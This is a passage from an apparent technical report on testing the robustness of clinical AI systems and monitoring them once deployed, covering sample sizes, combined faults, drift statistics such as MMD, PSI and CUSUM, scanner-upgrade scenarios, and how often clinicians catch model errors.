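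The specification should also fix the mix of paraphrases, because a vendor could otherwise improve its result considerably by using more synonyms. In Sadanandan and Behzadan's chest X-ray test, swapping in a synonym flipped 6–8% of answers, restructuring the sentence flipped 10–15%, and changing how the question asked about presence or absence ("Can X be identified?" instead of "Is there X?") flipped 25–35%.

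The 5-point limit should depend on how much harm clinicians are willing to accept. If the copilot drafts 20,000 reports a year and 5% of the requests contain typos, a 5-point drop on those 1,000 requests would mean about 50 more faulty reports a year. The limit has to be lower if the radiologists consider that too many. The hospital should set the limit before it sees any results, because it may be tempted to relax a limit that a favoured product has just missed.

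### How many cases a test needs

Small drops are hard to detect. In a paired test, where the model handles each case with and without the perturbation, the number of cases depends on two quantities. One is the drop the hospital wants to detect, *d*. The other is *c*, the share of cases that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right. A standard approximation is

*n* ≈ 7.85 × (*c* − *d*²) ÷ *d*²

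This number gives an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of *d*, with a 5% risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed.

| True drop | 5% of cases change | 10% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 970 | 1,950 | 3,900 |
| 3 points | 430 | 860 | 1,740 |
| 5 points | 150 | 310 | 620 |
| 10 points | Impossible | 70 | 150 |

Detecting a drop in accuracy half as large takes roughly four times as many cases. A test also needs more cases when corruption makes some wrong answers correct, because these partly offset the correct answers that become wrong. *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that stronger image corruption pushed originally correct answers further towards error and some wrong answers towards the correct option. A test at high severity may therefore need more cases to detect the same drop.

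Pairing greatly reduces the number of patients needed. Detecting a fall from 90% to 87% would take about 860 pairs if 10% of cases change, but about 3,540 patients (1,770 per group) if the two groups contain different patients. The vendor test has a fixed pass mark for each vendor because a direct comparison of two vendors, with 200 scans each from different patients, would reliably detect only gaps of about ten points or more. Because MRI uses no ionising radiation, a hospital could also get real pairs by scanning some volunteers on two machines.

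Many published tests are too small to detect modest drops in performance. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) had five language models question simulated patients in 85 cases. Of ten difficult patient behaviours, only one produced a statistically significant drop in all five models, and those drops were 19 to 31 points. Smaller drops in the other results could be real, but 85 cases are too few to tell.

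A drop therefore does not pass just because it is not statistically significant. Otherwise, a vendor could pass by testing only ten patients. The typo test prevents this by applying its limit to the upper end of the confidence interval. With 600 pairs and 10% of cases changing, the interval extends about 2.5 points either side of the measured drop, so the copilot would pass with a net loss of up to 14 correct reports, or 2.3 points.

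### Combining the results

Suppose a hospital tests two models. Model A drops 2 points on the general tests and 10 on the domain-specific ones, while model B drops 6 on the general tests and 5 on the domain-specific ones. Which model counts as more robust depends on how the hospital combines the two numbers.

| Rule | Model A | Model B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.0 | 5.5 | B |
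| 80% general, 20% domain-specific | 3.6 | 5.8 | A |
| Worst case | 10 | 6 | B |
| At most 5 points in each family | Fails domain-specific | Fails general | Neither |

The balance tips at a general weight of five ninths, or about 56%. Above that, A has the lower average drop.

Equal weights make sense when nobody knows how often each fault occurs, but each type of fault then counts in proportion to the number of tests that cover it. If a hospital averages over three noise tests and one metal-streak test, noise gets three quarters of the weight. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a check for double counting. The tester takes two corruptions, trains a separate model on each, and sees whether each model also resists the other corruption. If both do, the two tests probably measure much the same weakness, and the hospital can merge them or give each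 half the weight.

**Weighting by frequency** estimates the number of extra errors in practice. It suits tasks where errors do similar, limited harm and someone usually corrects them, such as drafting appointment letters. The 80/20 split would be right if four out of five faulty inputs had typos or mild blur and one had a fault specific to medicine. But if errors on inputs with medical faults did four times as much harm, the two families should have equal weight (80 × 1 and 20 × 4), and B would again be the better choice. For most clinical tasks, the weight should therefore be frequency multiplied by harm, although any figure for harm is a judgement.

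**The worst case** suits tasks where a single miss can kill or disable, such as flagging bleeds on brain scans. Its weakness is that the largest measured drop partly reflects chance. Suppose a model's true drop is 5 points on each of 20 tests, and each measurement has a standard error of 1.3 points, about what 600 pairs give. The largest of the 20 measured drops will average about 7.4 points, and a vendor that ran more tests would look worse. The hospital can correct for this by repeating the worst test on new cases and using the second result.

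**A separate minimum for each family** suits faults that always affect the same patients. Someone with a metal hip has streaks on every pelvic scan, and someone whose local clinic owns a Philips machine gets Philips images every year. Good results on typos help neither patient. Minimums can also reject every product, as in the table, whereas an average always ranks some product first. However, a strict minimum may exclude a product that would have done more good than the clinic's current practice.

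A hospital could combine these rules by first rejecting products that miss a minimum, then choosing among the rest by a weighted average. It should look at accuracy under each fault as well as how far it drops, because a model that falls from 95% to 89% is still more useful than one that falls from 70% to 69%.

### Two faults at once

In practice, faults often occur together. For example, a patient in pain may move during an MRI scan, and the radiographer may then shorten the scan, which adds noise. Testing movement and noise separately can miss their combined effect, even if each alone lowers the model's score by as much as it did before.

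Suppose a model flags a scan when its score is above 0.50, and a scan with a tumour scores 0.70 when it has no motion or noise. Motion and noise each lower the score by 0.12. Either fault alone leaves 0.58, so the model still flags the tumour. Together they leave 0.46, and the model misses it. If many scans are like this one, two faults that seem harmless alone will together make the model miss many tumours. The combined drop in detected tumours can also be smaller than the sum of the separate drops, because a tumour that the model misses under either fault alone counts as only one miss when both are present.

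Both patterns appear in Luo and colleagues' test. The table shows drops in diagnostic accuracy, averaged over the five models.

| Patient's behaviour | Sum of the separate drops | Drop with both |
|---|---|---|
| Invents symptoms and speaks incoherently | 20.0 | 37.9 |
| Invents symptoms and withholds facts | 32.2 | 38.6 |
| Invents symptoms and holds firm misconceptions | 32.7 | 41.4 |
| Withholds facts and holds firm misconceptions | 20.2 | 18.8 |
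| Withholds facts and dominates the conversation | 18.1 | 11.5 |
| Withholds facts and speaks incoherently | 7.5 | 9.6 |

Average accuracy rose by 2.4 points with incoherent speech alone, so a tester who ran only single tests would have dropped it. When combined with invented symptoms, incoherent speech added more than 15 points to the drop in accuracy. A rambling account may hide the inconsistencies that would reveal the invention. Luo and colleagues did not test how well doctors would diagnose the same patients, so some of these cases may have been nearly impossible to diagnose.

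*Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effects of typos and non-native English mostly overlapped. On general-knowledge questions, severe typos lowered Llama 3's score by about 19 points and non-native phrasing by about 21, but the two together lowered it by only 27. On open-ended conversations, however, two of the four models lost more than the sum of the two separate losses. How the effects combine on one task is therefore a poor guide to how they combine on another.

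Wan and Wang ran the largest search for such combinations, using everyday photographs and questions about them. They applied five kinds of image change and five kinds of text change at four strengths each, which makes 40 single tests and 400 combinations per question. Qwen2.5-VL passed the clean version and all 40 single tests on 540 questions. It failed at least one combination on 155 of those questions (28.7%), although it failed only 0.5% of all the combinations tested on them. When they reran the failures, about 90% recurred, so random variation explains few of them.

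That 28.7% shows that passing all the single tests is weak evidence about an individual case. It does not show that combinations are unusually harmful, because each question had 400 more chances to fail and the average harm was additive. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy fell by 2.1 points in the single tests and by twice that, 4.2 points, in the combinations. The other three models showed nearly the same pattern.

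A hospital cannot repeat this search with medical cases that radiologists must read, because ten faults make 45 pairs, and five severity levels for each fault bring the total to 1,125 combinations. *TestifAI* (2026) explains that software testers often reduce such numbers with a covering array, a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs at least once. But two other methods found more failures in Wan and Wang's data. With 25 tests per question, covering arrays found 53–57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models. Starting with the strongest changes found 65–68%, and starting with the combinations that had most often broken other models found about 80%.

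This suggests a cheap procedure. Clinicians name three to five pairs of faults that tend to occur together, and the tester adds any pair that broke an earlier product. Each case then runs four times: clean, with each fault alone, and with both. The extra harm is

extra harm = drop with both − drop with the first − drop with the second

If the result is well above zero, the pair needs its own line and pass mark in the specification. The tester should start at the highest severity that clinicians consider realistic, but also try one level lower. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5-VL passed every single-change test and all 25 combinations at maximum strength, 14% failed some milder combination. For text, the tester must also record the order of the changes, because *Brittlebench* found that order can affect how much harm the same two changes do.

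### Objections to fixed lists

The most serious objection is that a list contains only faults that somebody foresaw, and probably nobody would have foreseen the extra spaces in Gourabathina and colleagues' study. General tests are a partial safeguard because they take so little computing time that a hospital can run them without a reason to expect failure. In a few hours, it can test dozens of typos, formats and distortions that are not on its list, and add any that cause trouble. These tests would not protect it from failures caused by a new type of implant or a change in how a laboratory prepares tissue, and good results on general tests do not reliably predict good results on medical ones. Owotogbe and colleagues recommend that an audit also state and justify what it excludes. A buyer can then at least see which faults nobody has tested.

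Developers may also train their models to pass the listed tests. If those tests match conditions in the clinic, this is partly good, since a copilot trained to cope with ghosting will help patients whose scans have it. It becomes a problem if the model learns the particular simulation or the particular cases, as partly happened in Di Salvo and colleagues' experiment.

Hidden test sets reduce this problem. The list of conditions can be public while an independent group keeps the scans, the wordings and a few of the faults secret. The group should report only a pass or fail for each condition, because detailed scores help a developer tune the next version. It should also replace some cases after each round. This work needs funding, and a small specialty may not have enough scans to keep replacing them.

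No recognised body has agreed what the lists should contain. Xian and colleagues want researchers and clinicians to endorse specifications jointly, but they offer their own only as examples. According to Tamponi and colleagues, the EU had adopted only one international robustness standard by November 2025, a general overview of methods for neural networks, and the planned standards also contained little about particular fields. Tamponi and colleagues propose a catalogue of likely faults for each field and a shared collection of tests that developers can add to.

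People agree more on how to write a list of tests than on what to put in it. Owotogbe and colleagues asked 128 practitioners to rate 43 requirements for robustness audits, including a defined scope and thresholds that fit the field, and 81% of the ratings were favourable. But these requirements were principles, and the same practitioners might disagree about whether a copilot may lose 2 points or 5 on scans with ghosting. Until a professional body settles such questions, a hospital can write its own list and publish it with the pass marks. Hospitals that buy the same product could then at least see where their standards differ.

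## Monitoring a deployed system with general and clinical signals

Every test case has a known answer, but once a hospital is using the system, the correct answers become known late or not at all. Label delay, the time between the system's output and the correct answer becoming known, varies widely between tasks.

| Output | What later shows whether it was right | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|
| "Bleed" on a head CT scan | The radiologist's report | Minutes to hours |
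| High risk of dying in hospital within two weeks | The hospital record | Two weeks, plus time for reporting |
| "New lesion" in a drafted MRI report | A biopsy or follow-up scan | Weeks to months |
| "No cancer" on a mammogram | Symptoms or the next screening round | Up to several years |

Patients a system flags usually get further tests, while those it clears go home. A hospital therefore learns the positive predictive value (PPV) of the system's alarms long before it learns how many ill patients the system missed.

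Clinicians can also change the outcome a model predicts by acting on its prediction. If a model correctly warns that a patient is likely to die and treatment then saves the patient, the warning will look like a false alarm in the record. One study reviewed in *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) found that this feedback can make a successful model appear to get worse. Retraining the model on such records could do harm.

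Hospitals therefore also need signals that are available the same day, and these can be divided into general and clinical signals, much as the tests are. General signals, such as a change in the input data or in the mix of outputs, require no medical knowledge, while clinical signals, such as a new scanner protocol or a radiologist's corrections, do. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* similarly separates technical monitoring, which includes input drift and confidence, from clinical monitoring, which includes missed diagnoses and how often physicians override the system.

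The most basic general signal is whether the system is running. *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Stanford Health Care monitors its AI for system integrity, performance and impact. In a conference talk, *Trust but verify*, Keyes (2025) explains system integrity as the model's ability to find its input data and deliver its output to the right place quickly and reliably. Performance monitoring checks that the system stays accurate as medical practice changes, and impact monitoring checks that it still benefits clinicians and patients. For each system, Stanford's plan specifies what to measure, when to review it, who must act and what they should do.

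### Comparing new cases with old ones

A two-sample test estimates whether two sets of cases could have come from the same source. A common one is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The monitor first gives every pair of cases a similarity score, which is 1 for identical cases and approaches 0 as they become more different. It then calculates

MMD² = average similarity of two old cases + average similarity of two new cases − 2 × average similarity of an old case and a new one

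If nothing has changed, all three averages are about the same and MMD² is close to zero. Suppose that after a scanner upgrade, the average similarity is 0.60 between two old scans, 0.64 between two new scans, and 0.50 between an old scan and a new one. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.64 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.24.

The monitor tests whether 0.24 could be due to chance by mixing the old and new scans, splitting them at random and repeating the calculation, perhaps 1,000 times. If only four of the random splits give 0.24 or more, chance is an unlikely explanation. MMD can also detect a change in spread, which a comparison of averages would miss. If half the scans become brighter and half become darker, the average brightness stays the same but MMD rises.

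The result shows only that the data differ, and with enough scans even a trivial difference will set off an alarm. This is a particular problem with embeddings. PathoROB showed that they carry a lot of information about the hospital, so a monitor comparing them would probably react to almost any change of laboratory or scanner.

A monitor can also look for individual cases that are unlike the rest. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tried this on 898 old chest X-rays from one of two National Health Service (NHS) trusts. The software flagged 78 of them, most of which had quality problems such as poor positioning. But the team had used the same X-rays to set the threshold, in a way that would flag slightly under 10% of them, so the number flagged is weak evidence of how common such problems are. Some of the team work for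 Newton's Tree, the company that makes the platform.

A vision-language model, which takes both images and text, could also rate the quality of each image. Ouaari, Vorwalder and Pfeifer (2026), in *Assessing VLM Reliability for Medical Image Quality Evaluation Under Corruption and Bias*, tested 16 such models and found them easily swayed by text. Telling the models that an image came from an old device lowered their scores by an average of 14.7%, although the image was the same. Some models gave corrupted mammograms higher scores than clean ones. A hospital that used such a monitor would at least need to withhold the scanner's age and the site's name from the model.

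### Outputs, confidence and disagreement

The mix of a system's outputs is often the easiest signal to collect. Counting outputs could have revealed the low scores on Philips images in the Swiss mammography study, or the high recall rates of Google's system in London, before any cancer diagnoses were available.

The count still needs a sensible alarm threshold. *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives the example of an alert when the population stability index (PSI) exceeds 0.25. PSI adds up the following over all the categories of output:

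(new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

If the share of scans that a system flags as abnormal doubles from 20% to 40%, the PSI is only about 0.20. This alert would miss that change, which radiologists would want to know about, so the threshold should depend on the task.

If a model is well calibrated, a fall in its average confidence suggests a similar fall in accuracy. But calibration can fail after a shift in the data, and the model may be just as confident about images it gets wrong.

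Monitoring disagreement between models avoids relying on one model's estimate of its own confidence. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) trained five models to detect bleeding in the brain and ran them alongside a commercial product on 2,919 CT scans. This method doesn't require access to the product's internal workings, which vendors rarely provide.

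| | Product right | Product wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with the product | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 34.9% |

Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but it missed the 138 errors with full agreement. Fang and colleagues describe these as a small percentage of cases, though they were 23% of the product's errors. Most involved very faint bleeds or features that look like bleeding, which probably confuse most models. If all five models had trained on images from the same scanners, they might also fail together on a new scanner.

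The warnings improve accuracy less where bleeds are rare. Fang and colleagues looked at scans where the product found no bleed but the five models disagreed with it, and assumed that a radiologist would correct every error among them. When 30% of patients had a bleed, these corrections improved accuracy by 3.4%, with false alarms on 1.1% of cases. When 5% had one, accuracy improved by 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases. An outpatient clinic may therefore need a stricter threshold than an emergency department, even with the same product.

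Fang and colleagues suggest also tracking average agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but they did not test this.

### Adding up small deviations

Suppose the MRI report copilot drafts 100 brain reports a week at one site, and about 20 of them normally mention a white-matter lesion. Chance alone makes this count vary, with a standard deviation of 4, so a rise to 25 is hard to notice in any single week. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small deviations until they cross a limit:

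new sum = old sum + this week's count − 20 − 2, or 0 if the result is negative

The 20 is the usual count, and the 2 is an allowance that keeps ordinary variation from building up. Resetting negative sums to zero prevents a run of low weeks from hiding a later rise. In this example, the limit is 16, and the true average rises to about 25 from week 4.

| Week | Reports with a lesion | Count − 22 | Sum |
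|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 17 | −5 | 0 |
| 3 | 22 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 26 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 23 | 1 | 5 |
| 6 | 27 | 5 | 10 |
| 7 | 24 | 2 | 12 |
| 8 | 28 | 6 | 18 (alarm) |

Five high weeks in a row triggered the alarm. No single week was remarkable, since even the highest count, 28, would be reached by chance in about one week in 30.

A lower limit detects changes sooner but raises more false alarms. The table gives approximate averages for this example. The third column assumes 100 charts, the number a hospital group would need to follow ten findings at five sites with separate charts for rises and falls.

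| Limit | Time between false alarms, one chart | Time between false alarms, 100 charts | Time to detect a rise from 20 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.3 years | 1.2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| 16 | 6.5 years | 3.4 weeks | 8 weeks |
| 20 | 18 years | 9 weeks | 10 weeks |

A limit that seems strict for one chart can therefore produce a false alarm nearly every week across a hospital group. Raising the limit from 12 to 20 delays detection by about four weeks. That delay may be acceptable for a copilot whose drafts a radiologist checks, but not for software that decides which brain scans a radiologist reads first.

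A count can also rise because the patients have changed. If a site opens a memory clinic, its patients will be older and have more white-matter lesions. A risk-adjusted CUSUM allows for this by comparing each output with the probability expected for that patient. In a chart designed to detect a doubling of the odds, a positive output adds 0.51 to the sum if its expected probability was 20%, but only 0.29 if it was 50%. A negative output subtracts 0.18 if the expected probability of a positive was 20%, and 0.41 if it was 50%.

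Luis and colleagues used charts of this kind, adjusted for age and sex, on two commercial chest X-ray products. They used simulation to set each chart's limit so that it had about a 5% chance of a false alarm. Most findings remained stable, but four charts signalled a change, including one for a mass in the middle of the chest. They did not correct for the number of charts, so a product with 20 findings, each checked for rises and falls, would produce about two false alarms. They also did not check whether the products had become less accurate, so the four signals may not reflect a real problem.

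### Clinical signals

General signals can show that something has changed, but people usually need clinical information to find out what changed and whether it matters. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends tracking general measures of drift alongside coding practices, device characteristics, patient mix and how often clinicians override the system.

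**Scanner and protocol metadata.** Every scan file records the manufacturer, software version and settings. A new value in one of these fields can show when a shift began and its likely cause before there are enough cases for a statistical test. One study in El Arab and colleagues' review linked differences in false alarms to the scanner's manufacturer and to image artefacts. Without the manufacturer's name, the hospital would have had only an average false-alarm rate across all manufacturers.

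When a laboratory replaces a test, the results may arrive under a new code, and a model configured for the old code will treat the test as missing. The units may change too. Laboratories often report older tests for troponin, a sign of heart damage, in nanograms per millilitre and newer ones in nanograms per litre, so the same concentration appears as a number 1,000 times larger. A general monitor might detect the jump, but someone who knows the tests can prevent the fault by updating the model's inputs on the day of the change.

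**Agreement with the signed report.** Comparing a system's output with the radiologist's final report gives feedback within hours. It is a fairly independent check if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the output. With a copilot, the radiologist starts from the AI's draft, so agreement may rise because the drafts improve or because the radiologist checks them less carefully. Luis and colleagues asked four readers at each of two trusts to accept or reject AI outputs over ten sessions. Acceptance stayed at around 72% at one trust, while their model implies a rise from about 71% to 83% at the other. They say they cannot tell whether this rise was justified trust or automation bias.

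Overall PPV can hide a problem at one site, but splitting the data by site or patient group makes each figure less certain. If a site has 20 flagged patients a month and 80% of the alarms are normally right, the monthly figure will often be 9 points too high or too low by chance. An alert for a gap of 10 points, which *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI* gives as an example for subgroup accuracy, would often go off when PPV had not changed. Small groups need a CUSUM chart or a longer measurement period.

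**Edits to drafted text.** The monitor should count changes to findings, sides, measurements and negations separately from changes to wording, because the number of words a radiologist changes is a poor measure of error. Changing "left" to "right" is a one-word edit, while a radiologist who dislikes the copilot's style may rewrite a whole paragraph without changing its meaning.

Hospitals may use one language model for several tasks, such as drafting MRI reports and summarising patients' notes. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (2025) proposes monitoring each of the model's capabilities across all the tasks that rely on that capability. If the model starts dropping negations in its summaries, the hospital can check the MRI drafts for the same error before radiologists complain. The proposal does not specify how often to check or how many errors should set off an alarm.

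### A scanner upgrade at one of five sites

Suppose the copilot drafts 100 reports a week at each of five sites, and one site upgrades its scanner's software. The table shows what the signals might look like for three possible consequences of the upgrade.

| Signal | Sharper images, no harm | Smoothing hides small lesions | Left and right swapped in drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD on images | Alarm | Alarm | No change |
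| Mix of findings | No change | Slow fall in lesions | No change |
| Confidence | No change | Perhaps no change | No change |
| Disagreement between models | No change | Rises only if other models still detect the lesions | No change |
| Scanner metadata | New software version | New software version | New version and a new orientation format |
| Radiologists' edits | No change | More lesions added, if radiologists can see them | More corrections of side |

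In the first case, the general alarm is real but probably harmless, because the metadata explains it and neither the findings nor the edits have changed. The hospital can make the new images the baseline for that site, since otherwise the alarm will keep going off and staff will learn to ignore it. It should also keep the original baseline, because a series of small resets could hide a large change over several years.

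Soon after an upgrade, the absence of a clinical signal is weak evidence that the change is harmless. Suppose radiologists normally correct a finding in 6% of drafts, or 12 of the 200 that the site produces in two weeks, and the hospital investigates if the number reaches 19. If the true rate were still 6%, the count would reach 19 by chance about 3% of the time. But if the upgrade had raised the rate to 9%, the count would still reach 19 less than half the time. The hospital should wait for more cases, or have radiologists review extra ones, before it decides that the upgrade is harmless.

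The second case shows why it helps to compare sites. If the new software smooths small lesions out of the image, the radiologist may not see them either, and then will have no reason to edit the draft. The only signs may be the image alarm and a slow fall in the number of lesions found at that site while the counts at the other four stay level.

In the third case, a serious clinical fault sets off no general alarm. Suppose the upgrade changes how the scanner records which way the patient is facing, and the copilot misreads the new format. The radiologist's viewer still displays the scan correctly, but the copilot works from a mirror image. Because the two halves of a brain look much alike, the images as a group hardly change. The copilot finds the same number of lesions with the same confidence, and other models given the mirrored scan will agree with it. The fault shows up only in the orientation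 field and in radiologists' corrections of "left" and "right".

Pooling the sites would weaken that signal. If corrections at the upgraded site double from 6% to 12%, the rate across all five sites rises only to 7.2%. Counting left-right corrections separately would make the fault much easier to spot, because they are normally rare.

### Harmful shifts at seven hospitals

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) looked for such shifts in the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Their model used 91 items, such as laboratory tests and imaging reports, to predict each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on admissions from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use in 2019 and 2020. The study was retrospective, so no clinician acted on the alarms.

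Their monitor was general. It used MMD to compare the model's predictions for new patients with those for earlier patients, so it needed no record of who had died. The team chose to combine MMD with model predictions after adding artificial faults to the data, including random noise and swapped inputs, and checking which of several methods detected them best. Perturbations used to test models before deployment can therefore also test monitors. To follow changes over time, the team compared the most recent 14 days of data with earlier data, moving the 14-day window forward one day at a time.

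The monitor's alarms did not simply follow the size of the clinical event:

| Change | Did the monitor detect a shift? |
|---|---|
| Two hospitals adopted a more sensitive troponin test | No |
| One hospital changed how often it ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer | Yes |
| Patients came from nursing homes or other acute-care hospitals | Yes |
| A model moved from academic to community hospitals | No |
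| A model moved from community to academic hospitals | Yes |
| The COVID-19 pandemic began | Not over the whole period, but yes in April 2020 |

A change in how often doctors ordered BNP, which helps diagnose heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps rule out blood clots, caused a detectable shift in predictions. The troponin upgrade did not, although a new laboratory test seems like an obvious threat. The pandemic result shows that a short shift can be missed when the data are analyzed over a long period.

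The model also performed worse for some groups of patients after the BNP and D-dimer changes. The AUC fell by 0.12 for people with respiratory disease. It fell by 0.26 for people with diseases of the nervous system after the BNP change, and by 0.16 for people with digestive diseases after the D-dimer change. These figures are less certain than the reported margins suggest, because Subasri and colleagues calculated the margins by training the model five times with different starting values, which doesn't capture chance differences between patients. They also give conflicting dates for the two changes.

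The general monitor detected these shifts, but finding the cause required knowledge of the laboratory, and finding the harm required splitting patients by diagnosis. Clinically meaningful drift can also occur without an obvious fall in overall performance, as in a study by Kore and colleagues that El Arab and colleagues cite. A hospital would have missed that drift if it monitored only accuracy, and might have thought the model was failing if it monitored only inputs.

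Subasri and colleagues also used the alarms to decide when to retrain the model, and report that this raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with leaving the model unchanged. Because AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model would have to have fallen to 0.56 or below, which is close to guessing. However, the AUCs they report for groups of diagnoses are mostly between 0.75 and 0.87. Retraining may have helped, but the size of the gain is doubtful.

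### How common monitoring is, and what prevents it

Most guidance recommends monitoring, but there is much less evidence of hospitals doing it. *Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems* reviewed 19 frameworks and found that 16 called for monitoring. A second review, *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), examined 25 earlier reviews. These consistently recommended monitoring but offered no settled methods, alarm thresholds or responses, and they included little evidence from systems in routine care.

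Their search for original studies found 1,214 records, of which only 18 qualified. Some of these were laboratory robustness studies or studies of governance, so fewer still monitored a live system. Most of the 18 came from wealthy countries, and radiology was the most common field. The team did not search reports from hospitals, vendors or regulators, so they probably missed some unpublished monitoring.

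According to Stanford HAI's *Operationalizing Real Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, radiology accounted for about 76% of the AI devices the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, and many of these radiology systems are in use with limited monitoring. None of the sources cited here gives a reliable figure for the share of hospitals that monitor their systems.

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), by Rao, Keller and colleagues for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts. The report covers AI in all industries, with a focus on generative systems, but many of the obstacles it describes apply to hospitals. Correct answers are late, expensive or unavailable. Organisations often have no agreed baseline for measuring change, and their logs are spread over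 several computer systems. Vendors may also release new versions faster than customers can adapt their monitoring.

Of the obstacles to monitoring, cost is the hardest for hospitals to solve with better statistics. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that most health systems do not yet have the staff or money for comprehensive monitoring. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care and a co-author of its monitoring framework, asked in Scientific American whether AI would be viable if it increased the cost of care by 20%. Counting outputs and recording scanner versions is cheap, so a hospital with little money could start with those and pay for expert review only when something changes.

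Monitoring can fail because data isn't kept long enough. In the NHS study, the platform kept raw monitoring data for 30 days. The team tried to extract the second trust's data after that, so it lost the input and output results for that trust. A diagnosis may take months to confirm, so a hospital should keep monitoring data at least until the confirmed labels arrive.

Information is also split between organisations. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) expects developers to track drift and hospitals to track safety in the clinic, but warns that separate data stores may prevent them from combining the results. In the scanner example, neither could predict the fault alone if only the developer knew that the new orientation format causes errors and only the hospital knew which scanner had been upgraded.

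### Whether tests before deployment predict performance afterwards

Monitoring could show which robustness tests are worth running. If models that did badly on simulated ghosting also did badly on real scans with ghosting, hospitals would have good reason to run that test. Rao and colleagues cite a proposal to compare results from before and after deployment, and *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* calls formalising this kind of feedback "the next frontier".

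No published study appears to have compared clinical AI systems' robustness scores before deployment with their monitored performance afterwards. In El Arab and colleagues' review of 18 studies, robustness tests and live monitoring fall into separate groups. The closest evidence comes from silent trials, in which a system runs on current patients without showing its outputs to clinicians. In one silent trial, a model did much worse than it had on past data. This shows that ordinary test results can overstate performance on current patients, but it does not show that a robustness test would have predicted the drop.

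Comparing products' rankings before and after deployment would require many products. With only five, the two rankings would match perfectly by chance once in 120 times, and even a rank correlation of 0.9 would be barely convincing. A hospital could learn more by comparing faults within a single product. If the copilot drafts 20,000 reports a year and 2% of the scans have ghosting, 400 scans are affected. At the usual correction rate of 6%, radiologists would correct findings in about 24 of those drafts. If the rate were 12%, they would correct about 48, a large enough difference to detect. The hospital could repeat this for each fault in its specification and see whether the faults that reduced performance most in testing also led to the most corrections.

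## Which failures clinicians catch as they work

A radiologist's corrections can reveal a fault only if the radiologist notices it. Case-level oversight, in which the clinician who uses an output also checks it, therefore works like any other detector. Its catch rate is the share of the model's errors that the clinician notices and corrects, and the rest get through:

errors reaching patients = model's error rate × (1 − catch rate)

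Suppose a model errs on 2% of scans from a hospital's usual scanner and on 12% of scans from a new one.

| Scans | Model's error rate | Catch rate | Errors reaching patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual scanner | 2% | 60% | 0.8% |
| New scanner, same catch rate | 12% | 60% | 4.8% |
| New scanner, lower catch rate | 12% | 30% | 8.4% |

If clinicians catch the same share of the model's errors on both scanners, the errors that reach patients increase sixfold on the new scanner, as the model's own errors do. If clinicians catch only half that share on the new scanner, the errors that reach patients increase more than tenfold. Clinicians would have to catch 93% of the model's errors on the new scanner to keep the rate of errors reaching patients at 0.8%.

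Clinicians also overrule some correct outputs. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the catch rate and *s* the share of correct outputs that clinicians wrongly change, then

final error rate = *e* × (1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*) × *s*

If clinicians wrongly changed 1% of correct outputs on the usual scanner, the final error rate would rise from 0.8% to about 1.8%, close to the model's own 2%. If they wrongly changed more than about 1.2%, checking would add more errors than it removed. A study of oversight therefore needs to count both the errors clinicians correct and the errors they introduce.

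### Why the catch rate may fall after a shift

Laws such as the EU's AI Act require human oversight of high-risk systems, but this doesn't guarantee that overseers will catch any particular share of errors. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) argues that error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is of identifying them, and how well the available interventions work. A new scanner can make errors less detectable and the overseer less able to identify them.

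Noise or movement in a scan that causes a model to make an error may also leave the radiologist unsure, which gives them more reason to accept the model's answer.

Whether clinicians catch an error also depends on habit. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs, and then miss the few errors it does make. On the old scanner, 49 out of 50 outputs were right, so radiologists learned that checking rarely turns up an error. They may check just as little on the new scanner, where about one output in eight is wrong.

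The catch rate could also rise. If the model starts making obvious mistakes, clinicians will probably become suspicious and check everything more carefully. The direction of the change probably depends on whether clinicians can see the new errors. The fall from 60% to 30% is only an illustration, because none of the experiments described below measured catch rates before and after a real change of equipment.

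### Visible and invisible failures

| Failure | What a clinician needs in order to notice it | Test that could expose it beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Garbled or cut-off report | A glance at the text | General: typos, deleted words, odd formats |
| Report on the wrong body part | A glance at the request | General: images that don't belong. Domain-specific: scans of each body region |
| Left and right swapped | The scan open beside the draft | Domain-specific: altered orientation data |
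| Plausible but wrong finding | An independent reading of the scan | Domain-specific: simulated artefacts, or an image of another disease |
| Finding left out | A search of the whole scan | General: blur and noise. Domain-specific: scans from each vendor |
| Invented symptom in a consultation note | A memory of the conversation | General: homophones. Domain-specific: negated symptoms |

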